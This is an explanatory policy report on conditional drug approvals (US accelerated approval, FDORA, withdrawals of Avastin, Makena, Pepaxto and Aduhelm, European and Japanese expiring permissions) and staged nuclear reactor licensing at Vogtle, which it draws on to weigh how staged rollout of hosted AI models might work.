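A company can sell its drug before the confirmatory trial is finished, so it loses little by delaying the trial. If a drug with $300 million in annual sales has a 50% chance of failing its trial and being withdrawn, delaying the result by a year adds $150 million in expected sales. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue.

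Companies do have some reasons to finish the promised studies. Some insurers restrict drugs that have only accelerated approval, and one refused to cover them for the first 18 months. A trial in patients at an earlier stage of disease can also open a larger market, which may help explain why so many full approvals cover a different use. These incentives are strongest for companies that expect their drugs to work.

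Tibau and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Drugs that later proved to extend survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning when they entered the market took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without it. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a delay as a warning sign. But a weak drug needs a larger and longer trial because a small benefit is harder to detect, so the delays don't prove that companies were stalling.

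Waiting for approval before starting a trial also makes it harder to recruit patients. In a randomised trial, some patients receive an older treatment or a placebo. Once the new drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctors without taking that chance, so fewer volunteer and some already enrolled may leave. The developer of a hosted AI model would find it easier to study its users, but would also struggle to find a comparison group once everyone had access.

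Folotyn had several of these problems. Its confirmatory trials were not underway when the FDA approved it, and enrolment became harder as doctors made the drug part of standard care. The company also failed to settle the dose for combining it with other treatments, and the drug changed owners in 2019.

Deadlines did little to counter this. In 2023, three researchers who had studied the timing of confirmatory trials wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as HCPLive reported. The FDA could threaten to withdraw a drug, but withdrawal would harm patients who relied on it as well as the company.

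### The case for the programme

Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a type of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months per patient, though the gains were surely uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) found evidence of longer survival for 27 of 90 cancer approvals and no such evidence for 30. The effect was unknown for the other 33.

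Accelerated approval can save more time for non-cancer drugs than for cancer drugs. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018. Three-quarters had become full approvals, and the programme had brought the drugs to market about four and a half years earlier. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements.

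Friends of Cancer Research argues that most unfinished cases are simply recent. Of the 110 approvals open at the end of 2024, 87 were less than five years old. The other 23 are harder to defend, but they make up only about 7% of all accelerated approvals ever granted.

Some trials are slow for good reasons. Brain diseases may take years to get noticeably worse, and a trial can't measure a drug's effect on survival until enough patients have died. Some diseases are so rare that recruitment takes years. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart. Stealth BioTherapeutics, the small company that developed a treatment for it, planned to fund its confirmatory trial with money it would get only if the treatment was approved. A rule that every trial must finish within three years would keep some useful drugs off the market.

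These are good arguments for approving drugs early, but weaker ones for excusing late trials for common cancers or trials that never measure what matters to patients.

### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval or within a set time afterwards. By the day of approval, the agency must specify the trial's conditions, which may include its design, enrolment targets and a completion date. If the FDA decides that no study is necessary, it must publish its reasons.

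Companies must now report on their progress at least every 180 days instead of once a year. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish these reports promptly in an easily searchable form. FDORA also made it an offence for a company not to conduct its trial with "due diligence", and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Richard Pazdur, when he ran the FDA's cancer office, described due diligence as putting the same resources and effort into the confirmatory trial as into the trial that wins approval.

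Congress did not define "underway". In March 2024, the FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a cancer drug from Regeneron, because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* quotes a frustrated Regeneron executive who wanted to know what "well underway" meant.

The FDA answered in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025. It generally intends to treat a trial as underway if:

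1. the trial has a target completion date that fits a prompt and diligent effort;
2. the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time;
3. enrolment has begun.

Enrolling patients in a preliminary phase, such as one to find the right dose, doesn't count. The company should also propose benchmarks that the FDA can check before it approves the drug, such as the number of patients enrolled or hospitals taking part. If recruitment is likely to collapse after approval, the FDA may require full enrolment first. Under the same approach, Northfield would set up its study of real Heron users before the first hospital got access.

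A company can also run a single trial for both purposes. An early analysis of the surrogate endpoint supports the accelerated approval, and the trial then continues until it can measure the clinical benefit. This removes the gap between approval and the start of the confirmatory trial.

The guidance is a non-binding draft that gives the FDA wide discretion. A company that misses a benchmark can explain why and present a plan to catch up. There are exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event, such as an outbreak. For example, the FDA approved Stealth's drug for Barth syndrome in September 2025, although the company did not have to begin enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026.

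FDORA deals mainly with late trials. It does not require the confirmatory trial to measure survival or quality of life, so companies may deliver the same inconclusive evidence sooner.

### Have the delays shrunk?

Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* looked at the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023. Ten had confirmatory trials underway or complete, and the exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. But many companies had started early before the law required it. In Tibau and colleagues' sample of successful cancer approvals, which go back to 1992, 79% had a trial in progress when the FDA approved the drug.

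Accelerated approvals with a confirmatory trial already in progress took a median of 2.8 years to become full approvals, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Some of the difference is a head start, because the time is counted from approval. If a trial takes five years and starts two years before approval, patients use an unproven drug for three years instead of five. Companies with stronger drugs may also be more eager to start, in which case requiring every company to start early would save less time than the difference between these medians. If a company delays its application until the trial is ready, patients wait longer for the drug.

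Studies disagree about the longer trend in how long cancer drugs take to move from accelerated to full approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, a change that AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) places between 2013 and 2017. Both could be right, since they cover different periods. The fall could also be partly due to missing data. If the analysis grouped drugs by the year of their accelerated approval, it could include a drug from 2022 only if that drug had converted within about two years, so it would leave out slower conversions.

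The same problem affects withdrawals. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but they published in 2024, too early for a drug approved in 2017 to have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn.

It is too early to know how much FDORA has helped. At the usual pace of about three years, trials of the first cancer drugs approved under the new law were not due to give answers until 2026. Even the 2.8-year median for trials that started early would be too slow for a frontier model that lasts 10 to 15 months.

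## How have drug regulators withdrawn conditional approvals?

Drug regulators have mostly withdrawn conditional approvals by persuading companies to give them up. By December 2024, 45 US accelerated approvals had ended, only three of them by FDA order. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) lists the three as Avastin for breast cancer in 2011, Makena in 2023 and Pepaxto in 2024. Another well-known drug, Aduhelm, left the market because its maker abandoned it.

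| Drug | Accelerated approval | Company reports failed trial | FDA proposes withdrawal | Approval ends | Failed trial to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | Feb 2008 | Nov 2009 | Dec 2010 | Nov 2011 | 24 months |
| Makena | Feb 2011 | Mar 2019 | Oct 2020 | Apr 2023 | 49 months |
| Pepaxto | Feb 2021 | May 2021 | Jul 2023 | Feb 2024 | 33 months |
| Aduhelm | Jun 2021 | No result | Never | Nov 2024 | – |

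### Avastin

Genentech already sold Avastin for bowel cancer when the FDA approved it for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in advanced breast cancer. The approval relied on one trial, in which Avastin delayed the cancer's growth by a median of 5.5 months, but patients did not live longer or report a better quality of life (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Two confirmatory trials that were already running found a smaller delay, and the FDA's drug centre concluded that they had not verified a benefit.

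The FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab; Hearing* (2011) describes the dispute that followed. Both sides agreed on Avastin's risks, which included holes in the gut and fatal bleeding, but disagreed about whether it helped enough to justify them. Genentech wanted to keep the approval while it ran another trial. It reasonably argued that the approval was for Avastin with paclitaxel, while the confirmatory trials had paired it with other chemotherapy drugs. However, Genentech itself had proposed those trials as the confirmation. The law allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug whose trial failed but didn't require it to, so the agency had to decide whether to wait.

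The FDA's outside cancer advisers voted twice to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer, 12–1 at an early meeting and 6–0 after a two-day hearing in June 2011, The ASCO Post reported. The commissioner withdrew the approval that November.

Some specialists disagreed with the FDA, and in July 2011 a committee from an alliance of 21 leading cancer centres voted to keep supporting Avastin's use for breast cancer, according to *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin*. Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reported that the drug cost about $88,000 a year and that Medicare would keep paying for it.

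### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it because a trial found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency thought would probably mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial was nearly four times as large, with about 1,700 women, and found almost no difference between Makena and placebo. Wayne State University's *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results* (2019) reports that 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. It also reports that 5.4% of babies in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group died or had one of several serious complications.

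AMAG, which then owned Makena, announced the result on 8 March 2019. The FDA withdrew the approval four years and one month later, on 6 April 2023. The FDA's drug centre took 19 months to propose withdrawal. The FDA then took ten months to grant the company a hearing, another 14 to hold it, and almost six more to decide.

The trial had also been slow. It started in 2009, before the approval, so it would have met the 2022 rule that a confirmatory trial should be underway, but the last patient visit was not until October 2018. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports that AMAG bought the drug in 2014 for $675 million and sold more than $1 billion of it while the trial was running.

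Makena was the only approved drug for these women, and in October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted only 9–7 in favour of withdrawing it. Five of the six advisers who practised obstetrics wanted to keep it while the company collected more data.

At the October 2022 hearing, Covis, which had taken over AMAG, conceded that the trial had not verified a benefit but argued that it had enrolled the wrong women (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). It said that most participants lived outside the US, many of them in Russia or Ukraine, and had a lower risk of early birth than the women in the first trial. The drug centre therefore looked for an effect among women at higher risk and among women with several risk factors, and found none. This time the advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13–1,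 with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented early births.

The order also ended the approvals of eight generic applications (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) called it the first time the agency had forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. With Avastin, the agency had removed only one use. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that doctors might still use up Makena they already had, and that pharmacies could still prepare products with the same active ingredient under certain conditions.

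### Pepaxto

Pepaxto was a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in patients who had already tried at least four other treatments. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) explains that the approval relied on results from 97 patients, 23.7% of whom responded, with no comparison group. Ten weeks after the approval, the drug's developer, Oncopeptides, sent the FDA the first results of its confirmatory trial, which compared Pepaxto with another drug in 495 patients.

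The median time before the cancer grew was 6.9 months on Pepaxto, compared with 4.9 months on the other drug. If the two drugs worked equally well, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5%. But median survival was shorter on Pepaxto, at 19.7 months compared with 25.0.

Oncopeptides then reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group and counted their cancers as having grown, although the agreed analysis plan did not allow this. This brought the 6% down to about 3%, and the company argued that the trial had succeeded. The FDA rejected the reanalysis because a company that can change its rules after seeing the data can often find a favourable result. The survival gap was also uncertain, as the data were compatible with anything from a 15% lower risk of death on Pepaxto to a 44% higher one. But the FDA could withdraw the approval without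 proving that Pepaxto shortened lives, because the required trial had not verified a benefit.

Oncopeptides stopped selling its drug Pepaxto in October 2021, at the FDA's request, and asked the agency to withdraw the approval. Three months later, the company retracted its request. It could do so without filing a new application because the FDA had not yet published the formal notice of withdrawal, according to Pink Sheet's *Fighting Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Hinders Other Sponsors' Applications, FDA’s Pazdur Says*. The dispute lasted two more years, although the drug never went back on sale in the US. Its European authorisation continued despite the FDA's withdrawal order, according to OncLive.

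For patients, then, the removal of Pepaxto took about five months from the failed trial. The legal process took 33.

### Aduhelm

The FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Biogen had earlier stopped its main trials because they seemed certain to fail, then revived the drug after reanalyzing the data. The FDA's advisers had recommended against approval.

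Insurers did more than the FDA to limit the use of Aduhelm. Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm* reports that Medicare declined to cover it generally and that many clinics never prescribed it. On 31 January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would abandon Aduhelm and stop the confirmatory trial. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy, and cited the time and money the trial would need and the better drugs that might arrive before the trial finished. Biogen had also looked for a partner to share the cost and found none. It supplied existing patients until 1 November, the date the FDA lists for the approval's withdrawal.

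Aduhelm's removal was the least contentious of the four, but it left open the main question of whether the drug would have passed its trial. The trial was meant to enrol 1,500 patients and would have taken about three more years.

### The expedited procedure

FDORA, the 2022 reform, replaced the hearing used for Avastin and Makena with a process conducted mostly in writing. The U.S. Code now gives four grounds for expedited withdrawal:

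- the company fails to conduct a required study with due diligence;
- the study fails to verify the predicted benefit;
- other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective;
- the company distributes false or misleading promotional material about the drug.

The first ground lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval because its trial is late, even if the trial has not failed. The earlier rules also included this ground, but FDORA tied it to the conditions that the agency now sets for each trial.

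In December 2024, the FDA published draft guidance on how it would use the procedure. Conti (2024), in *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, goes through the steps:

1. The FDA centre that approved the drug discusses its concerns with the company, which may agree to withdraw. If it doesn't, the centre normally consults outside advisers in public.
2. The centre sends the company a notice that proposes withdrawal and explains why. The public has 30 days to comment.
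3. The company can appeal in writing. The centre replies, and the company can then meet the commissioner or a deputy who had no part in the proposal. If the advisers have already met, the company needs a good reason to introduce new data.
4. The commissioner or deputy decides on the basis of the published file and responds to the public comments. The decision takes effect at once.

The company can ask for a meeting of advisers if none has taken place. Under the law, the FDA still "may" withdraw the drug's approval, but Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that the agency generally intends to do so once it has upheld one of the main scientific grounds.

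Pepaxto was the first drug to go through the new withdrawal procedure. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023, Oncopeptides appealed on 4 August, they met on 2 October, and the final decision came on 23 February 2024. The process took seven and a half months, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. Peter Marks, who made the decision, said all parties had known what needed to happen and when, according to Pink Sheet.

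These figures make the reform look more effective than it was, because the FDA now does much of the work before it sends the notice. The FDA proposed withdrawing Pepaxto 26 months after its failed trial, compared with 13 months for Avastin and 19 for Makena. Oncopeptides' change of mind caused some of that delay. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the law sets no deadlines for the steps, so a future case could take much longer than Pepaxto's. Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the FDA had still not finalised the guidance.

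### Why companies usually agree to withdraw

The FDA's list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, *Withdrawn*, has 31 entries. The agency ordered only the withdrawals for Avastin and Pepaxto. Companies withdrew most of the others after pressure from the agency. In late 2020, the FDA's cancer office began reviewing approvals whose trials had failed or were overdue, and four large drugmakers soon withdrew uses of their drugs (Mezher 2021, *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals*). Pink Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* later counted 20 voluntary withdrawals since December 2020.

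A large company often has little to lose by giving up an approval. When Merck gave up Keytruda's approval for one type of lung cancer in 2021, it could still sell the drug for many other cancers. Fighting the withdrawal would have drawn attention to a failed trial and annoyed the agency that decides on Merck's future products. A small company with one important drug has much more reason to fight, as Oncopeptides did. Genentech is an exception, because it fought even though it was large and had other uses for Avastin.

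Withdrawal orders burden the FDA as well. Pazdur, its former cancer chief, said staff had held dozens of meetings about Pepaxto and called even the expedited process "very arduous". Reviewers working on the dispute could not review other companies' drugs. He asked companies to consider the "greater good", which suggests the agency still relied on their cooperation.

The FDA sometimes abandons its attempts to withdraw a drug's approval. In August 2010, it proposed withdrawing approval of midodrine, a treatment for low blood pressure that it had approved in 1996. Karst reports that after a request for a hearing, the agency delayed scheduling one and instead invited comments on what trials the drug needed.

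Voluntary withdrawal is quicker than an order once a company agrees to it, but getting a company to agree can take years. The FDA approved the painkiller Celebrex in 1999 to reduce bowel growths in people with an inherited disease. Pfizer never completed the required study, but the use stayed on the label until 2012.

### What happens to prescribing

Doctors may use fewer of these drugs before the regulator acts. In a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Oncology*, Catherine Hwang and colleagues examined four uses of three cancer drugs that lost accelerated approval but stayed on sale for other conditions. Their data covered 762,752 patients with commercial insurance. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports their results for three of the uses:

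| Drug and use | Rise in monthly use before the bad news, per million patients | Later fall, per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib, follicular lymphoma | 52 | 63 |
| Romidepsin, T-cell lymphoma | 86 | 344 |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | 16 | 28 |

The "bad news" was either the publication of a failed trial or an FDA safety warning. Craven writes that use of the drugs fell after approval was withdrawn, whereas Hwang and colleagues write that it fell after the failed trials. Formal withdrawal came between 1 and 47 months after the results. It may have had little effect if most doctors had already stopped prescribing the drug when they read the results. But if they stopped only after withdrawal, a delay of 47 months exposed many patients to a drug that probably didn't help them.

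The study cannot fully separate these explanations. Hwang and colleagues note that few patients took the drugs and that other events could have changed prescribing at the same time. For example, better alternatives might have appeared, or insurers might have stopped covering the drugs.

Doctors did not always stop using a drug after an approval was withdrawn. Romidepsin's trial had included several types of lymphoma, and there was some evidence that the drug worked in certain patients, so doctors had a reason to continue prescribing it. The developer of a hosted AI model could stop a forbidden use only if it could recognise that use from users' requests.

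### Permissions that run out

An accelerated approval in the US has no end date, so a drug stays on sale until someone withdraws the approval. European and Japanese regulators can grant approvals that expire automatically.

A European conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year. Before it expires, the company must apply for renewal and report on the studies it owes. The European Medicines Agency assesses the application, and the European Commission decides. The authorisation lapses if the company doesn't apply, but in practice renewal becomes routine as long as the studies are still running, because there is seldom anything new to justify a refusal.

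The annual check did not spare the Commission a legal dispute over Ocaliva, a treatment for a chronic liver disease called primary biliary cholangitis. The Commission renewed the drug's authorisation for years while the confirmatory trial was running. When the trial failed to show a benefit, the Commission revoked the authorisation after a separate review rather than waiting for it to expire. The company challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, which temporarily suspended the revocation, so Ocaliva stayed on sale for a time. The court later lifted the suspension.

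Europe still acted before the US. Ocaliva's US approval ended on 24 November 2025, nine and a half years after it began, according to *Withdrawn*, the FDA's list for diseases other than cancer.

Japan uses longer periods, but only for regenerative medicines such as cell and gene therapies. A company can sell a treatment for a fixed number of years if the treatment seems safe and is likely to work. The company must then apply again, with new evidence, for full approval. Two treatments approved for a fixed period were Terumo's HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells that surgeons placed on a failing heart, and AnGes's Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation.

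Neither treatment received full approval. The authorities extended HeartSheet's conditional approval period so that Terumo could collect more data, but an expert panel found that the data did not show that the treatment worked. AnGes withdrew its application for Collategene after its later study failed to reproduce the earlier results. Both treatments then left the market.

The end date on Japan's conditional approvals seems to have mattered. Terumo and AnGes had to produce convincing evidence to keep their treatments on sale, whereas Pfizer kept Celebrex's US approval for a bowel condition for more than 12 years without completing its study. But two treatments are a small sample, and both companies might have given up under American rules too.

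Japan's end dates change who gains from delay more than they change the burden of proof. The US FDA can already withdraw a drug because the company's trial failed to verify a benefit, without proving that the drug does not work. But Makena's owners kept their approval throughout 30 months of proceedings, while a Japanese company that is late with its evidence risks losing its permission. The company loses this reason to finish on time if the regulator extends the period whenever a study is late.

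## How are nuclear reactors licensed in stages, and could AI rollout copy it?

US regulators let a new reactor reach full power in steps. The operator loads the fuel, starts a chain reaction, tests the reactor at no more than 5% of full power, and then raises the power in stages, holding it steady at each one. A staged licence limits how much harm a reactor can do while it is still unproven, unlike the drug approvals above, which mostly limit how long a company can sell an unproven drug.

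An AI developer could widen access to a hosted model in much the same way. This would work well for some dangers, but badly for those that one user or one stolen copy of the weights could cause.

### From loading fuel to full power

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Control rods and boron, a chemical dissolved in the cooling water, absorb neutrons, which slows the reaction. A running reactor is normally "critical", meaning that each split causes, on average, exactly one more. Splitting also leaves fission products, radioactive atoms that cause most of the danger to the public and keep producing heat after shutdown.

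The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a standard reactor design by Westinghouse, sets out the start-up sequence:

1. **Fuel loading.** Operators lower the fuel assemblies into the reactor in a fixed order. After each one, they compare the neutron count with earlier data or calculations.
2. **First criticality.** They withdraw control rods and dilute the boron, slowly enough that the startup rate stays below a tenfold increase per minute.
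3. **Low-power testing.** Below 5% of full power, they measure how strongly the rods slow the reaction and how it responds to temperature, and compare the results with the design predictions.
4. **Power ascension.** They raise the power in stages. Each stage has a hold point, where someone must evaluate and approve the test results before the power goes any higher.

At every step, the operators know roughly what they should see. An unexpected reading is a reason to stop even if nothing has broken.

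### What a low-power licence permits

Two federal rules define low power differently. One of them, *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets a company ask for a limited licence while a hearing on its full licence is still going on. It defines low-power testing as running at no more than 1% of full power, but also allows "further operations short of full power operation". Opponents have a right to be heard on any objection relevant to the limited activity. If they oppose the request, the presiding officer must make findings on the disputed points before acting on it.

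The 5% limit comes from eCFR's *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*. Before a plant gets an ordinary operating licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that people could be protected in a radiological emergency. That finding covers the surrounding area, generally out to about 10 miles for direct exposure and 50 miles for contaminated food. For a licence that allows only fuel loading, testing and training at up to 5% power, the finding only has to cover the plant's own site. The operator must still arrange medical care for injured workers, monitor radiation on the site, and have a way to alert state and local agencies.

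Congress also capped the first stage of a temporary operating licence at 5%, according to LegalFix's *§ 2242. Temporary operating license*. While preparing an earlier version of the emergency rule, the NRC described a requirement for a full-scale emergency exercise before a plant went above 5%.

The NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988) gives three reasons for accepting less evidence at this level:

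- A reactor running continuously at 5% contains about a twentieth of the fission products that matter most for public health.
- Safety systems have much less heat to remove. Ten hours after a typical reactor of one common type lost its coolant, it would need less than 10 gallons of water a minute, which the ordinary supply could easily provide.
- Accidents develop more slowly. Even in the worst case, operators would have at least 10 hours to act before a release.

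Some of the nearly 1,700 public comments raised good objections. One was that dangerous amounts of some fission products build up within 8 to 40 days even at 5% power. This is true, but the amounts are still much smaller than at full power. Iodine-131, for example, has a half-life of eight days. After t days at 5% power, a reactor holds this share of the iodine-131 that it would hold after a long run at full power:

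5% × (1 − 2^(−t/8))

After two weeks the share is about 3.5%, and it can never exceed 5%.

Commenters also pointed out that a new plant has inexperienced operators and undiscovered defects, and that some tests involve switching off safety systems. The NRC accepted both points but thought the smaller hazard during testing outweighed them. If an accident were five times as likely in a week of testing as in a week of normal operation, but could release only a twentieth as much radioactive material, the expected release would be a quarter of the normal one.

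The NRC also expected a plant to spend at most a few weeks near 5% power, and said it would not authorise steady running at that level for the full term of a licence.

### How Vogtle 3 reached full power

Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first AP1000 reactor in the United States, had a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The NRC must make its finding on emergency plans before it issues this kind of licence, so the 5% power stage at Vogtle was for testing the reactor, not for letting it start with less evidence.

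The NRC removed the conditions for each stage from its *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* after the tests. Its *Combined License Levy Nuclear Plant Unit 2*, for an AP1000 reactor planned in Florida, still contains them in full. *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024), an internal NRC email with a plan attached, lists when Vogtle's operator, Southern Nuclear, met the conditions.

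| Permission | What had to come first | Who opened the stage | Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel | All construction inspections and tests met their criteria | NRC, by a formal finding | Loading began October 2022 |
| Go critical and run at up to 5% | Tests with fuel in place | Operator, by written notice | 2 March 2023 |
| Test at up to 100% | Low-power tests | Operator, by written notice | 7 March 2023 |
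| Run normally at up to 100% | Power ascension tests | Operator, by written notice | 29 July 2023 |

The reactor first went critical on 6 March, so it completed its low-power tests in about a day. Power ascension took almost five months. Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) lists test levels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The reactor began supplying the grid on 1 April and reached full power on 29 May.

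Many of the tests involved making something go wrong on purpose. *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated Inspection Report* (Davis, 2023) describes one in which operators had to shut down the reactor from a workstation outside the control room and keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. In another, they tripped the main generator at 100% power to see whether the automatic controls could stabilize the plant. They also tested the loss of outside electricity at 25% and 50% power.

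In June, a faulty hydrogen system delayed the project by a month, as The Current (2023) reported. On 9 July, the reactor was at 45% power when falling voltage slowed its coolant pumps, and it shut down automatically. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023) records that the safety systems responded normally and that the operator reported the shutdown within three and a half hours. Georgia Power set aside $43 million of contingency money, mainly for the longer schedule. But the reactor produced more than 800,000 megawatt-hours of electricity during testing, before it officially entered service.

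Other plants have paused at different power levels. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee went through more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30%, 50% and 75% power, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*.

### Who decides at each hold point?

After fuel loading, the operator makes most of the decisions itself. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the licence holder reviews the test results and hold points. Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output* describes the site's engineers collecting and evaluating the data.

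The Levy licence gives the operator some discretion. The operator must confirm that results are "within the range of acceptable values predicted", or "otherwise confirm" that the systems do their job, so a result outside the predicted range is not an automatic failure. The operator must report any breach of the staged conditions to the NRC within 24 hours.

The regulator has to do little at these points, as Vogtle 4 shows. On the evening of Friday 26 April 2024, Southern Nuclear notified the NRC that it had completed the power ascension tests. That notice itself gave the company permission to run the reactor normally at full power. Gleaves told NRC colleagues on Sunday, partly so that the finance office could start charging the plant annual fees. Under the agency's template for an earlier notice, "no specific response" is required.

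The NRC does most of its work beforehand, so this is less like self-regulation than it looks. It approves the design, and the licence names the tests. Before Vogtle 4 could load fuel, the operator had to submit documents on 364 inspections, tests and analyses, and the NRC had to find that the plant met the criteria. NRC inspectors receive the start-up procedures at least 60 days before fuel loading and must review a procedure before they watch the test. The NRC's *Appendix A. Post Combined License Activities* also includes a staff proposal that Vogtle's operator report any change to the test programme within a month.

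The inspectors watch only some of the tests. In Davis's report, which covers April to June 2023, they observed two start-up tests, reviewed the results of others and found no problems. Before an AI regulator could safely let developers open their own stages, it would similarly need agreed tests and criteria, inspectors with full access, and penalties for false reports.

### Four histories

The NRC suspended the low-power licence for Diablo Canyon, a plant on the Californian coast, after its owner discovered a mistake in the earthquake calculations. The plant has two reactors laid out as mirror images, and engineers had used a diagram of the wrong one. Outside engineers rechecked the design and found more errors, which the owner had to correct before it got the licence back. Years of review had missed the original mistake, but the suspension was fairly easy to carry out because the reactor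 had no fuel in it yet and nobody relied on its electricity.

Most of the 1988 commenters had the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in mind. Its operators later ran a low-power test to see whether water would circulate through the reactor without pumps. The water in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure fell below the level at which the written procedure required a shutdown, but the operators kept the reactor running for several minutes. NRC inspectors saw this, and the agency kept the reactor shut until the owner had dealt with the failure. The low-power stage revealed a weakness in the staff when a mistake could do little harm. It also showed that operators may not follow a written limit if they want to finish a test.

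The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island, never entered commercial service. Local officials refused to take part in emergency planning because they did not think people could evacuate the island in time. The owner still got permission to run the reactor at low power, which made it radioactive. The owner later agreed with the state to close the plant, and workers had to dismantle the contaminated reactor. One of the 1988 commenters complained that Shoreham had been "irradiated unnecessarily" and wanted the NRC to refuse low-power licences to plants that might never get a full-power licence. The agency replied that it had addressed the issue in individual cases, including a 1985 opinion on Shoreham, and did not need a general rule.

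The complaint was reasonable, because a trial like that creates costs without helping anyone decide. The low-power tests could show that the reactor worked, but they could not settle the dispute, which was about evacuation.

The NRC's predecessor also gave some early plants "provisional" operating licences, which were supposed to be short, but several plants used them for many years. If the owner applied for a full licence in time, the provisional one stayed in force until the agency decided, so a slow review extended the permission. Unlike the Japanese cell therapies whose approvals ran out, these plants kept their permission after the intended period ended. An AI licence should therefore state what happens if the regulator has not decided by the end date. Returning the model to the previous stage would be better than letting the current permission continue, since it would give the developer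 a reason to submit its evidence early.

### What could stand in for power?

Reactor power is a good basis for staged permission because it is easy to measure, the hazard rises predictably with it, and operators can reduce it. No measure of AI access has all three advantages.

| Possible measure | Why it might work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users or requests | The developer can count and cap them, and ordinary failures grow with use | One skilled attacker may do most of the harm |
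| Computing per task | The developer can meter it | A little more may turn a failed attack into a successful one |
| Autonomy | Long tasks give errors more time to build up | An AI agent can delete a database in seconds |
| Tool access | The developer can add or remove tools one at a time | Tools combine, and a model that can write and run code can make new ones |

A cap on users limits common failures such as bad advice, but it works much less well when one user can do serious damage alone. Suppose one person in a million would use the model to release a destructive computer worm. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, and capping it at 5% of that size would still leave about five.

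Autonomy and tool access may be closer to what matters, but the danger can rise suddenly as they increase. A model that can only read a hospital's software might suggest a bad repair, which an engineer could reject. If the model can also change the live system, the same repair could shut down an intensive care unit. Nobody has a formula that predicts the hazard of letting a model make changes from a month of results with read-only access. With a reactor, physicists can calculate how much radioactive material 50% power will produce before anyone tries it.

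A reactor also tends to stay at the power level its operators choose. One commenter asked the NRC why it considered low-power tests safe when the Chernobyl reactor had exploded during a test at low power. The agency answered that in Chernobyl's design, the reaction could speed up as cooling water turned to steam. US reactors generally lack this effect, and where they have it, it is too weak to cause a dangerous surge.

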